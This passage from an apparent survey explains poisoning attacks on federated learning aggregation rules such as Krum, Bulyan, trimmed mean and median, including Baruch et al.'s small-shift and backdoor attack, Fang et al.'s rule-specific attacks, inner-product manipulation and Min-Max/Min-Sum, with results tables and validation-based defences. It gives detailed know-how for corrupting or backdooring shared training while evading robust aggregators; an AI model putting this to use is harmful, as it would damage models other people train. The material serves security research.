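One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the paper's message, that defences do not work outside their own assumptions, was a tautology. The reviewer also wanted a more thorough analysis of what is wrong with those assumptions. The area chair called the attack a useful contribution, but also noted that some of the rules may still be robust in their original setting.

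The objection is logically sound, but it leaves open how often the condition holds in ordinary training. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) measured the ratio of the honest gradients' variance to their norm over the first 100 steps of training, at several batch sizes. The rules it tested included MDA, which averages the most tightly clustered group of n − f updates. With batches of 32 examples, the ratio met MDA's condition for one malicious client but not for five. Since the gradient usually shrinks as training continues, the condition is probably harder to meet after the first 100 steps.

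*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may withstand an attack even when the condition fails. Some limit on the noise is still needed. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) points out that training would not converge with an unbounded ratio of variance to norm even if every client were honest. It proposes lowering the ratio by having clients accumulate their gradients over several rounds.

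A NeurIPS reviewer also objected to the claim that the attack defeats all existing defences, because the paper had left out DRACO. The published version names DRACO as an exception. In DRACO and similar defences, several clients compute gradients on the same examples, so the server can detect discrepancies regardless of the honest spread. DRACO is of little use in federated learning, though, because clients would have to share their data.

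### How much accuracy the attack cost

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients, the minimum Bulyan requires when twelve are malicious. For MNIST they trained a network with one hidden layer and almost 80,000 parameters, which reached 96.1 percent accuracy without an attack. For CIFAR-10 they used a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million parameters, which reached 59.6 percent. This is weak compared with the 91.7 percent that *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports on the same dataset when only honest clients contribute.

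They first measured what the shift does when nothing dilutes it, by shifting every parameter of every client by zσ.

| Shift z, all clients | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

Guessing at random would give about 10 percent on either dataset, so a shift of one standard deviation destroys most of what the CIFAR-10 model had learned. The paper's explanation for the difference is that MNIST is an easy task, so the clients' gradients soon point in similar directions, while on CIFAR-10 they vary more and the attacker can shift the update further. All the figures are the best accuracy in any round, because the server tests the model after every round and keeps the best version. A server without a test set would probably end up with a less accurate model.

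In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 20 percent of the clients were malicious and z was 1. The losses in accuracy below are relative to the accuracy without an attack, and the last column lists the converted values.

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy (%) | Accuracy left (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66 | 20 |
| Bulyan | 52 | 29 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 33 |
| Plain average | 28 | 43 |

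Krum's 20 percent is almost the same as the 20.9 percent from shifting every client by one standard deviation. This is what one would expect if Krum selected a malicious update in nearly every round, because it would then apply the full shift.

With only 5 percent of clients malicious, or two or three of the 51, the model trained with Krum still lost 33 percent of its accuracy. In the simplified calculation above, Krum selects the malicious update in this case too, but that update's score is only a few percent lower than those of the honest updates. Small differences between real honest updates could then lead Krum to select an honest one in some rounds, which would explain the smaller loss.

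On MNIST, with twelve malicious clients and z = 1.5, the rules ranked in the same order. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and the plain average did best. The paper reports that Krum selected the malicious update here too, although 1.5 is above the limit of 1.36. That limit is only approximate, because real parameters are neither independent nor exactly normal.

The abstract of the published version reports that fewer than 25 percent of the clients can reduce accuracy by 50 percent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. This is more damage than in the first version, where even shifting all the clients by 1.5σ on MNIST reduced accuracy by only 19 percent.

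### The shifts in the experiments exceed the formula

The values of z in these experiments do not follow from the paper's derivation. With n = 51 and f = 12, the attacker needs 14 honest clients further out than itself. Dividing 14 by all 51 clients gives a z of about 0.60, and dividing it by the 39 honest ones gives about 0.36. The MNIST experiment used 1.5. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1 with about ten malicious clients, for which the formula allows even less than it does for 12. Baruch and colleagues explain that they started from the 1.75 of their example and stayed at or below 1.5 to leave room for errors in estimating μ and σ, but that example has 24 malicious clients out of 50.

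At z = 1.5, only two or three of the 39 honest clients lie further out than the malicious ones, so the malicious value cannot be the median of all 51. The attack must have succeeded for other reasons, which differ between the rules.

Krum does not use the median, and its limit of about 1.36 comes from distances alone. For Bulyan, the formula should use the numbers from the second step. If all twelve malicious updates are among the 27 selected, the attacker needs only two of the 15 selected honest updates to lie further out than the malicious ones. The formula then gives about 1.11. Dividing by all 27 instead gives about 1.45, which is close to the value used in the experiments.

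A malicious value can do damage under the trimmed mean as long as it is among the values that the rule averages, even if it is not the median. With ten malicious clients out of 51, z = 1 and normally distributed honest values, the median lies about 0.3σ above the honest mean, and the rule averages the 31 values closest to it. These include all ten malicious values, while most of the honest values that the rule discards lie below the honest mean. The result is a shift of about 0.5σ, more than double the 0.2σ shift from a plain average of all 51.

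The experiments show that the rules fail, but z = 1.75 is a poor guide to what an attacker with a quarter of the clients can do unnoticed. A server with a different outlier test might catch a shift of 1.5σ that these rules miss. Anyone reproducing the attack also has to choose z by trial and error. *FedSECA* found the formula ineffective with a small number of organisations as clients and instead used a value slightly above 1, chosen by how much damage it did to an undefended model.

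Zhang and colleagues used the formula unchanged in their benchmark. Averaged over all the defences and settings they tried, the attack reduced accuracy from 95.1 to 57.6 percent on MNIST, but only from 71.2 to 70.1 percent on CIFAR-10. They attribute the weak result on CIFAR-10 to a small z and conclude that z needs tuning by hand. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the formula depends only on n and f, not on the dataset. Baruch and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, with their CIFAR-10 model much more fragile than their MNIST model. The benchmark used different networks for both datasets, and the ratio of σ to the gradient may well have differed too.

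In the same benchmark, the attack did much more damage on MNIST when clients had heterogeneous data. When clients computed one gradient per round and had similar data, the attack reduced average accuracy from 96.9 to 88.7 percent. With heterogeneous data, average accuracy fell from 93.7 to 31.6 percent. A larger σ among honest updates lets the attacker make larger shifts, although it also makes μ and σ harder to estimate from a few clients' data.

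### Hiding a backdoor in the same range

An attacker who wants a backdoor searches the range μ ± zσ for suitable parameter values, rather than pushing every parameter as far as possible. The values should make the model misbehave on the chosen inputs and otherwise change its behaviour as little as possible.

The attacker starts from the estimated mean μ and trains the model on the backdoor examples. The quantity it minimises is

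α × (error on the backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (penalty for moving away from the original parameters).

The penalty is the sum, over all parameters, of the squared change divided by (zσ)². A change smaller than zσ adds less than 1 to the penalty, and the amount added grows with the square of the change. The model can therefore change most where honest clients vary most. After this training, the attacker moves any value still outside μ ± zσ to the nearest edge of the range, and all the malicious clients send the result. A larger α makes the backdoor stronger but easier to filter out, so the attacker uses the smallest α that works.

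Baruch and colleagues again used 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, and set both z and α to 0.2. This z is below even the stricter limit of 0.36, so the doubts about the larger shifts do not apply.

In one experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model assign a single training image to the next class, so that a 3 would be classified as a 4. The model produced the attacker's chosen class more than 95 percent of the time. Accuracy on MNIST fell by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6 to 57.9 percent under the trimmed mean, 54.4 percent under Krum and 54.2 percent under Bulyan.

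A more ambitious backdoor used a pattern that would trigger it on any image. In each round, the attacker took 1,000 random images, set the 5 × 5 pixels in the upper left corner to full brightness and labelled them all as class 0. The table gives the percentage of other images with the pattern that were assigned to class 0, and the model's accuracy on normal images.

| Aggregation rule | Backdoor, MNIST (%) | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, MNIST (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
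|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Plain average | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| No attack | – | – | 96.1 | 59.6 |

A server operator would have no reason to suspect anything on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the model lost between four and eight percentage points of accuracy under the three robust rules. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop, but Baruch and colleagues argue that an operator would not know this on a new task. They acknowledge in the published abstract that backdoors do reduce accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100.

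### Why plain averaging did best, and why it is still unsafe

The plain average performed best in both kinds of experiment, although it is the only rule whose result a single client can shift by any amount. It did well because the honest updates dilute the malicious ones. If a share f/n of the clients shifts a parameter by zσ, the average moves by only (f/n)zσ, which was 0.24 × 1.5σ = 0.36σ per round in the MNIST experiment. The robust rules dilute the attack less because they discard honest updates and keep the malicious ones, and Krum does not dilute it at all.

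Dilution also explains the backdoor results. With z = 0.2 and 24 percent malicious clients, the average moves by at most about 0.05σ. The 7.3 percent result on CIFAR-10 is no better than chance with ten classes. On MNIST, though, this small shift was enough for the backdoor to work on more than a third of the patterned images.

These results do not show that plain averaging is a defence, because the attacker was not targeting it. An attacker with 24 percent of the clients can move the average by a full σ by setting z to about 4.2, and a server that only averages has no test that would reject such a value. In a further MNIST experiment with z = 1 and α = 0.5, the backdoor worked on every patterned image under plain averaging, while accuracy on normal images was still 95.6 percent, higher than under the robust rules.

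An attacker who does not know whether the server uses plain averaging can prepare for both cases. Baruch and colleagues suggest that one malicious client send an extreme update while the others send the small shift. If the server averages, the extreme update determines the result. If it uses Krum, Bulyan or a trimmed mean, the rule discards the extreme update, but the small shifts remain.

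## Attacks computed against a known rule: the work of Fang et al.

Baruch and colleagues send the same small shift whichever aggregation rule the server uses. Fang and colleagues, who presented their paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2020, instead assume an attacker who knows or guesses the rule and calculates, in every round, the updates that do the most damage under it. The poisoning is untargeted, and the attacker might be a competitor of the company that runs the model.

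### Pushing each parameter backwards

Suppose a parameter stands at 2.0 and would rise to 2.3 in this round if every client were honest. An attacker that wants to undo the training should push it down, ideally below 2.0. For each parameter j, let wⱼ be the value after an honest round and wⱼ′ the value after the attack. Let sⱼ be +1 if the parameter would have risen and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker chooses its f updates to maximise

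s₁(w₁ − w₁′) + s₂(w₂ − w₂′) + … + s_d(w_d − w_d′).

In the example, the parameter adds 0.4 to the sum if the attack brings it to 1.9. If it overshoots to 2.6, it subtracts 0.3, even though it is also far from where it should be.

Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler objective that counts deviation in any direction as a success. They compared the two objectives on MNIST with logistic regression, a linear classifier. The table gives the percentage of test images the trained model misclassified.

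| Aggregation rule | No attack (%) | Any deviation (%) | Deviation backwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 87 | 80 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 10 | 52 |
| Median | 13 | 12 | 29 |

Under the trimmed mean and the median, the simpler objective did no harm. The attacker pushes each parameter in whichever direction gives the larger deviation. That direction probably changes from round to round with the random arrangement of the honest values, so the pushes cancel out. Under Krum, the simpler attack lowers every parameter by the same amount in every round. These pushes add up, which would explain why the simpler attack did even better than the directed one. *PoisonedFL* (2024) later identified inconsistency across rounds as a general weakness of the published attacks.

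### The version for Krum

Krum returns a single client's update, so the attacker needs it to select a malicious one. Finding the best f malicious updates exactly is too hard because each has d free values and Krum's choice depends on them in a complicated way, so Fang and colleagues simplify the problem.

1. One malicious client shifts every parameter of the current model by the same amount λ against its expected direction. Its update is −λ where the parameter would have risen and +λ where it would have fallen.
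2. The other f − 1 malicious clients send near-copies of this update, within a Euclidean distance of 0.01. Exact copies would support it slightly better, but the server could easily spot them.
3. The attacker looks for the largest λ that Krum accepts. It starts from an upper limit, runs Krum on its own machine and halves λ until Krum selects the shifted update. If λ falls below 0.00001, it gives up.

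The near-copies lower the shifted update's score. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the shifted update, 19 of these neighbours are near-copies that add almost nothing to the score, so nearly all of it comes from only 59 honest updates.

The maximum λ depends on how widely the honest updates are spread. Suppose again that all d parameters vary independently among honest clients with the same σ, and that the average honest change is small compared with σ. The shifted update's squared distance from each honest update is then about d(σ² + λ²), so its score is about 59d(σ² + λ²). An honest update has 78 honest neighbours at a squared distance of about 2dσ², so its score is about 156dσ². The shifted update has the lower score, and is therefore selected, as long as λ is below about 1.28σ.

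If the average honest change is not small, the attacker has to use part of this 1.28σ allowance to get back to the current model. An average change of 0.5σ per parameter leaves about 0.78σ for λ, and Krum accepts no λ if the average change is above 1.28σ.

The upper limit for the search follows from the same comparison of scores. Let S be the lowest score of any honest update, counting only honest neighbours, and let D be the largest distance between an honest client's model and the current one. Fang and colleagues prove that an accepted λ satisfies

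λ ≤ √(S / ((n − 2f − 1)d)) + D/√d.

In the simplified case, this is about 1.63σ + σ, or 2.6σ. Krum rejects that value and also half of it, 1.31σ, which is just too large. The search then settles on 0.66σ, about half the largest value Krum would have accepted. The paper acknowledges that its approximations are not optimal, and a finer search would be an easy improvement.

### The version for the trimmed mean and the median

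The trimmed mean and the median treat each parameter separately. In the best attack on them, all malicious clients send values below the lowest honest one if the parameter would have risen without the attack, and above the highest honest one if it would have fallen.

Suppose eight honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for one parameter, and two malicious clients both send 0.9. The server discards the two lowest and two highest values, which removes both malicious values but also the honest values 7 and 8. The remaining values, 1 to 6, average 3.5, while the mean of all eight honest values is 4.5.

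The malicious values lower the average without being included in it. They take the lowest places, which low honest values would otherwise have filled, so the only honest values the server removes are high ones. Sending minus a million instead of 0.9 would give the same 3.5. The median of the ten values is also 3.5, halfway between 3 and 4. A plain average of all ten would be 3.78, which is closer to the honest mean than the result of either robust rule.

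In this example the parameter still rises, but more slowly. If all ten values are 4 lower, the honest values run from −3 to 4 with a mean of 0.5, and the two malicious clients send −3.1. The trimmed mean is −0.5, so the parameter falls instead of rising. Like the shift of Baruch and colleagues, the attack reverses training once the spread of the honest changes is large compared with their average.

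With more clients, the effect is easy to estimate if the honest values follow a normal distribution. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the trimmed mean averages the lowest three quarters of the 80 honest values, and the result is about 0.42σ below the honest mean. The median is about 0.31σ below it. Krum can return an update that is up to 1.28σ away in every parameter, so the attack should affect it most.

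All values beyond the honest extreme work equally well, so the attacker can choose one that is less conspicuous. Fang and colleagues draw values at random between the honest extreme and a point a factor of two beyond it. These values can still be far from the honest ones, because clients in their experiments send whole models, so the factor applies to the parameter itself instead of its change. If the honest values of a parameter lie between 0.50 and 0.52, the attacker may send 0.25, which is below the lowest honest value by more than twelve times the width of the honest range. The trimmed mean and the median do not penalise this distance, but Krum's scores would, and a separate outlier test on the server would detect it.

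### Full and partial knowledge

The attacks described so far assume full knowledge. An attacker with partial knowledge averages the models that its own f clients would have sent after honest training, then compares this average with the current model to estimate whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. In a neural network trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the estimate was right for 72 percent of the parameters with 50 clients and 76 percent with 100, where a fifth of the clients were malicious in both cases.

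Against Krum, the attacker then uses its own f honest models as stand-ins for the other clients' models. It searches for a λ at which Krum would select the shifted model from a set containing only that model and the stand-ins. If it finds none, it adds a copy of the shifted model to the set and searches again, repeating this until it finds a λ that works.

Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker has to guess where the honest values end. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its own clients' values for each parameter. It then sends random values between μ − 4σ and μ − 3σ for a parameter that is about to rise, and between μ + 3σ and μ + 4σ for one that is about to fall. If honest values are normally distributed, the probability that none of the 80 honest values lies beyond the 3σ mark on the attacker's side is about 90 percent. For the 4σ mark, it is 99.8 percent.

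An attacker with partial knowledge still needs the malicious clients to pool their models in every round, which Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider unrealistic in *XFED*. If a fifth of a million phones were malicious, the attacker would have to keep 200,000 devices in touch through a command server that a firewall might detect. Fang and colleagues allow for an attacker that registers fake clients instead of hijacking real ones. That removes the coordination problem, but the fake clients would have to get past whatever checks the operator makes on new devices.

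### How much damage the attacks did

Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Every client computed one gradient per round, and the attacker poisoned every round. The server had the exact number of malicious clients and used it to set its rules, which favoured the defence.

Fang et al. used four datasets: MNIST; Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing; CH-MNIST, which has 5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer; and a set of 569 breast cancer cases, each described by 30 measurements. To make the data heterogeneous, they divided the clients into as many groups as there were classes and gave each example to the group for its class with probability 0.5. With ten classes, a probability of 0.1 would amount to a random distribution.

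The table shows the error rates of the neural networks in percent. The three numbers in each cell are for no attack, an attack with partial knowledge and an attack with full knowledge.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
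| Breast cancer | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

With Krum, the Fashion-MNIST model did no better than random guessing, which gives an error rate of 90 percent with ten classes. Krum did worst on every dataset except the breast cancer cases, where the median did equally badly. This agrees with the estimates of 1.28σ for Krum, 0.42σ for the trimmed mean and 0.31σ for the median. The estimates also suggest that the median should do slightly better than the trimmed mean, but on MNIST the median's error rate was twice as high.

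Attackers with full knowledge did little better against Krum than those with partial knowledge, possibly because the full-knowledge attacker pushes against the single update that Krum would have selected, whose direction is noisy. The partial-knowledge attacker averages twenty honest updates, which may give a better estimate of the direction of training.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the size of the inputs, because CH-MNIST images have 4,096 pixels, MNIST images have 784, and the breast cancer cases have only 30 measurements. The experiments cannot confirm this, since the CH-MNIST model also had a different architecture and one fifteenth as many training examples as the MNIST model.

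Bulyan did not stop the attack either. With logistic regression on MNIST, updates computed against Krum raised Bulyan's error rate from 14 percent to 36 percent under partial knowledge and to 38 percent under full knowledge. The experiment met Bulyan's requirement of at least 83 clients when 20 are malicious, since it used 100.

Cruder attacks did much less damage. When malicious clients drew random values from a normal distribution fitted to the honest updates, the MNIST error rates hardly changed. Such values vary as much as honest updates do but have no common direction. Flipping labels had more effect in some cases, raising the median's error rate on MNIST from 6 to 16 percent and Krum's on CH-MNIST from 29 to 43 percent.

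The paper also includes a data-poisoning attack that optimises the poisoned examples. Producing 240 of them for a training set of 6,000 took ten days on a graphics processor. They raised the error rate of a centrally trained model from 10 to 16 percent, but by no more than two percentage points under the three robust rules. In the same setting, a partial-knowledge attacker who wrote updates directly raised the error rate from 23 to 85 percent under Krum, from 12 to 27 under the trimmed mean and from 13 to 19 under the median.

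In this last test, the values computed for the trimmed mean raised plain averaging's error rate from 10 to 54 percent, twice the trimmed mean's 27 percent. Plain averaging had done better than the robust rules in the experiments of Baruch and colleagues. The results differ because of how far the malicious values are from the mean. When 20 of 100 clients send values about 3.5σ from the mean, they move the plain average by 0.7σ but the trimmed mean by only 0.42σ. The trimmed mean therefore limits the damage but does not make the attack harmless.

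A server can also test the model after every round and keep the best version. For the MNIST network, this reduced the error rate under the partial-knowledge attack from 75 to 69 percent with Krum, from 14 to 12 percent with the trimmed mean, and from 28 to 11 percent with the median. Fang and colleagues call the improvement slight, but it removed most of the damage for the median. It did not help the median at all against the full-knowledge attacker. Going back a few rounds when the training error suddenly rises would not work either, because the error kept falling normally during the attack.

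### When the server uses a different rule

An attacker that guesses the wrong aggregation rule loses much of its advantage. The next table gives error rates for logistic regression on MNIST when the attacker has partial knowledge.

| Attack computed for | Krum (%) | Trimmed mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Krum | 70 | 15 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 14 | 25 | 20 |

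The attack on the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. It places every parameter three to four standard deviations from the honest mean, so the whole update is more than three times as far from that mean as an honest update is, and Krum rejects it. The attack on Krum stays so close to the honest updates that it only slightly changes the order of the values that the trimmed mean and the median sort. Fang and colleagues say that it transfers well to these two rules, but it raises their error rates by only three to five percentage points, compared with 56 for Krum. Both attacks affect the median, partly because the paper uses the same attack against the median and the trimmed mean.

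In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 17 defences, the Fang attack was among the strongest overall, reducing average accuracy from 95.1 to 60.9 percent on MNIST and from 71.2 to 50.5 percent on CIFAR-10. But large random noise and updates with reversed signs did about as much damage on average, because several of the defences cope poorly even with large, obvious changes. Calculating the update carefully helps the attacker mainly against rules that would reject a crude one.

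### More malicious clients and more varied data

On MNIST, the attacks began to have a clear effect when 10 to 15 percent of the clients were malicious, and error rates generally rose as that share increased. Krum's error rate was erratic. With logistic regression, it fell when the malicious share rose from 5 to 10 percent, perhaps because the result depends so heavily on which single update Krum selects.

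A threshold of 10 percent malicious clients is at least a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for a large phone network, but one malicious hospital in a consortium of ten would just reach it.

Heterogeneous data helped the attacker. As Fang and colleagues made the clients' data less alike, the error rates under the trimmed mean and the median rose, both with and without an attack, while Krum's fluctuated. The attacker can exploit only the differences between honest clients. If all eight honest clients in the earlier example had sent 4.5, the trimmed mean would have been 4.5 whatever the other two sent. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when clients computed one gradient per round. The attack reduced average accuracy from 74.7 to 53.3 percent with similar data, and from 63.0 to 29.1 percent with heterogeneous data.

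The server can reduce these differences by having clients train longer before reporting. With the median, error rates fell as clients took more steps per round, but with ten steps the attack still raised the error rate by more than 30 percent. Trimming more values than there are malicious clients also weakened the attack, but made the model slightly less accurate when nobody attacks. As the server trims more, the trimmed mean approaches the median, which moves by 0.31σ in the estimate above, compared with 0.42σ for the trimmed mean.

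### Why the theorems still stand

Yin and colleagues proved that the errors of the trimmed mean and the median shrink at close to the best possible rate, but the attacks raised the error rates of both rules several times over. Fang and colleagues explain that the proofs are asymptotic, meaning that they show how fast the error shrinks as the data grow but leave out constant factors. If N is the number of examples per client, errors of 1/√N and 100/√N count as the same order, even though the second is always a hundred times as large as the first.

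The trimmed mean's bound leaves an attacker much room. With MNIST divided among 100 clients, each has 600 examples, and 20 malicious clients make the sum f/(n√N) + 1/√(nN) about 0.012. But the full bound of Yin and colleagues multiplies this by the number of parameters d, which is 7,850 for logistic regression on MNIST. The result is about 96, before the factors for the noise in the gradients and the share of values trimmed. A limit that large on the distance between the trained model and the best one barely restricts how many digits the model gets wrong.

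Constants are only part of the explanation. Fang and colleagues write that the asymptotic bounds still hold under their attack, but Yin and colleagues assume that all clients draw their examples from the same distribution. A heterogeneity of 0.5 breaks this assumption, so the theorems do not cover most of the experiments.

The attack on Krum also falls far outside the conditions under which Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is safe. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, their theorem requires a typical entry of the true gradient to be more than about 36 times σ. In the simplified calculation, the attack works only when the typical entry is below 1.28 times σ.

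### Rejecting updates that make the model worse

Comparing updates with one another had failed, so Fang and colleagues tried measuring each update's effect on the model. They assume the server has a small validation set, which in their experiment was 100 labelled images. For each client, the server runs the aggregation rule twice, once with that client's update and once without it, and uses the validation set to measure how much worse the update makes the model. It then discards the f most harmful updates and aggregates the rest.

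One version of the defence measures harm by the error rate on the validation set, and the other by the loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in each answer. A combined version removes every client that either test would remove. The table gives the test error rates for logistic regression on MNIST in the partial-knowledge setting.

| Rule and defence | No attack (%) | Attack on Krum (%) | Attack on trimmed mean (%) |
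|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 13 |
| Krum, error rate test | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| Krum, loss test | 14 | 58 | 14 |
| Krum, both tests | 14 | 48 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| Trimmed mean, error rate test | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Trimmed mean, loss test | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean, both tests | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Median, error rate test | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Median, loss test | 13 | 20 | 13 |
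| Median, both tests | 13 | 19 | 14 |

The loss test completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, bringing the error rate back from 23 to 12 percent. It also undid the attack on the median. The error rate test was much weaker, probably because the error rate is a much coarser measure than the loss. With 100 images, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 will often not change it at all.

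The loss test reduced the error rate under the attack on Krum only from 72 to 58 percent. The near-copies probably explain this. If the server leaves out the malicious update that Krum selected, Krum can select one of the 19 near-copies instead, and the model is as bad as before. If the server leaves out any other malicious update, Krum's selection usually does not change. Each malicious client therefore appears harmless when the server tests it alone, even though together they ruin the model.

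Both tests can also do harm, because they always remove f clients and the model loses honest updates when the wrong ones are removed. When the server aggregated with the median, adding the error rate test raised the error rate under the attack designed for the trimmed mean from 19 to 25 percent. Fang and colleagues add that the tests slow down learning from new kinds of data, because an honest client with unusual examples can look malicious. *FedVal* (2023) counts the loss test among the stronger defences against poisoning, but objects that the server has to know the likely number of malicious clients in advance.

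The attacker in these experiments did not know about the validation step. An adaptive attacker could train on its own clients' data to estimate how much each malicious update raises the loss, and then choose smaller shifts so that its updates look no more suspicious than those of unusual honest clients. The return to 12 percent therefore shows only that the loss test stops this particular attack on the trimmed mean.

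## Later attacks and how little the attacker needs to know

Fang and colleagues designed each attack for a particular aggregation rule, and an update computed for Krum did little harm under the trimmed mean. Later attackers don't need to know the rule, because most rules accept any update that lies about as far from the others as an honest one does. Some also don't need to see the honest clients' updates, and in one attack the malicious clients don't communicate with each other.

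### Short updates that point the wrong way

Most guarantees for robust rules limit the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that direction matters more. A small training step reduces the error only if the output points roughly the same way as the true gradient g. The inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, is positive when the angle between them is below 90 degrees and negative when it is larger. If the inner product is negative, the step makes the model worse.

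In inner-product manipulation, every malicious client sends −ε times the honest mean, where ε is a positive number. With ε = 0.1, the malicious update points in the opposite direction to the honest mean and is a tenth as long. Late in training the gradient is small, so the honest mean is close to zero, while individual honest updates still scatter widely around it. The malicious update then lies well inside that scatter.

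Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 for one parameter, and three malicious clients each send −0.1. Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and selects the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of −0.1 are its two copies and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244, while the lowest honest score is 0.0304. Krum therefore returns −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

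Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious under Krum and 12 under the median. Krum failed when ε was small and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. The simplified calculation from the earlier sections, in which all parameters vary independently with the same σ, gives the same pattern. Of the 12 neighbours in a malicious update's score, ten are copies and two are honest, so Krum selects the malicious update as long as (1 + ε)‖g‖ is below about 3.3σ√d. At ε = 0.1 the attack works until the gradient is three times as long as the typical honest deviation, σ√d, but at ε = 10 only if the gradient is less than a third as long. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against reversed updates, but they scaled the updates to a large length, which lets Krum reject them.

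The median fails for a different reason. If 12 of 25 clients send values below all the honest ones, the median is the lowest of the 13 honest values. For normally distributed values, this is about 1.67 standard deviations below the honest mean, so the parameter moves the wrong way whenever the mean change is smaller than that. Even ε = 0 stopped the training, because the 12 attackers then send zeros and the median is usually zero. It is nonzero only if all 13 honest values have the same sign.

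Xie and colleagues argue that a bound on distance is not enough, without claiming that the earlier theorems are wrong. This is not quite fair to Krum, whose theorem also limits the angle between its output and the gradient g. But that theorem requires ‖g‖ to exceed η√d·σ, where η is about 59 with 11 malicious clients out of 25. The attack needs ‖g‖ to be at most about a twentieth of that threshold, so the theorem does not rule it out. A more serious limitation of the experiments is that 44 to 48 percent of the clients were malicious, close to the most that either rule allows.

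### Going as far out as the honest clients do

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* writes the attacks of Xie and colleagues and Baruch and colleagues in the same form. The malicious clients send an estimate of the honest mean plus a multiple of a harmful direction. Baruch and colleagues use the standard deviation of each parameter as the direction, and Xie and colleagues use the negative of the mean. Both fix the multiple in advance.

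Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, a paper from the NDSS security conference of 2021, instead compute the largest multiple that the honest updates themselves would justify. Let x₁, x₂, … be the honest updates the attacker knows, and m the update that all malicious clients send. The two versions of the attack make m as extreme as possible within these limits:

- Min-Max: maxᵢ ‖m − xᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖
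- Min-Sum: Σᵢ ‖m − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

Min-Max keeps the malicious update m no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum keeps the sum of m's squared distances to the honest updates no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update.

The malicious update m satisfies the Min-Sum limit exactly when it is no further from the honest mean than the furthest honest update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to a set of updates equals the number of updates times the squared distance from that point to their mean, plus a constant. A server that rejected m for its distance from the honest mean would therefore have to reject at least one honest client as well. The proximity assumption fails here because m is at least as close to the mean as the furthest honest update and still does harm.

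If all parameters vary independently with the same σ, Min-Max and Min-Sum both allow a shift of about σ per parameter. They differ when honest clients fall into opposing groups. Suppose half the honest updates lie a distance a to one side of the mean and half lie the same distance to the other side. At right angles to the line between the groups, Min-Sum allows a shift of a, while Min-Max allows about 1.7a. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Max as the looser limit. They use this to explain why Min-Sum mostly did better against Krum and Bulyan, which filter strictly, and Min-Max mostly did better against several rules that average many updates.

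Neither inequality includes the aggregation rule, so the attacker does not need to know it. The attacker does not need the honest clients' updates either, because it can use the updates its own clients would have sent if they had trained honestly. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for an attacker with only this information. There were 50 clients with similar data, 20 percent of the clients were malicious, and each client computed one gradient per round. The entries for the attacks are losses of accuracy in percentage points, and "tailored" is a version that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fitted to each rule.

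| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Fang et al., rule known | Tailored, rule known | Baruch et al. | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
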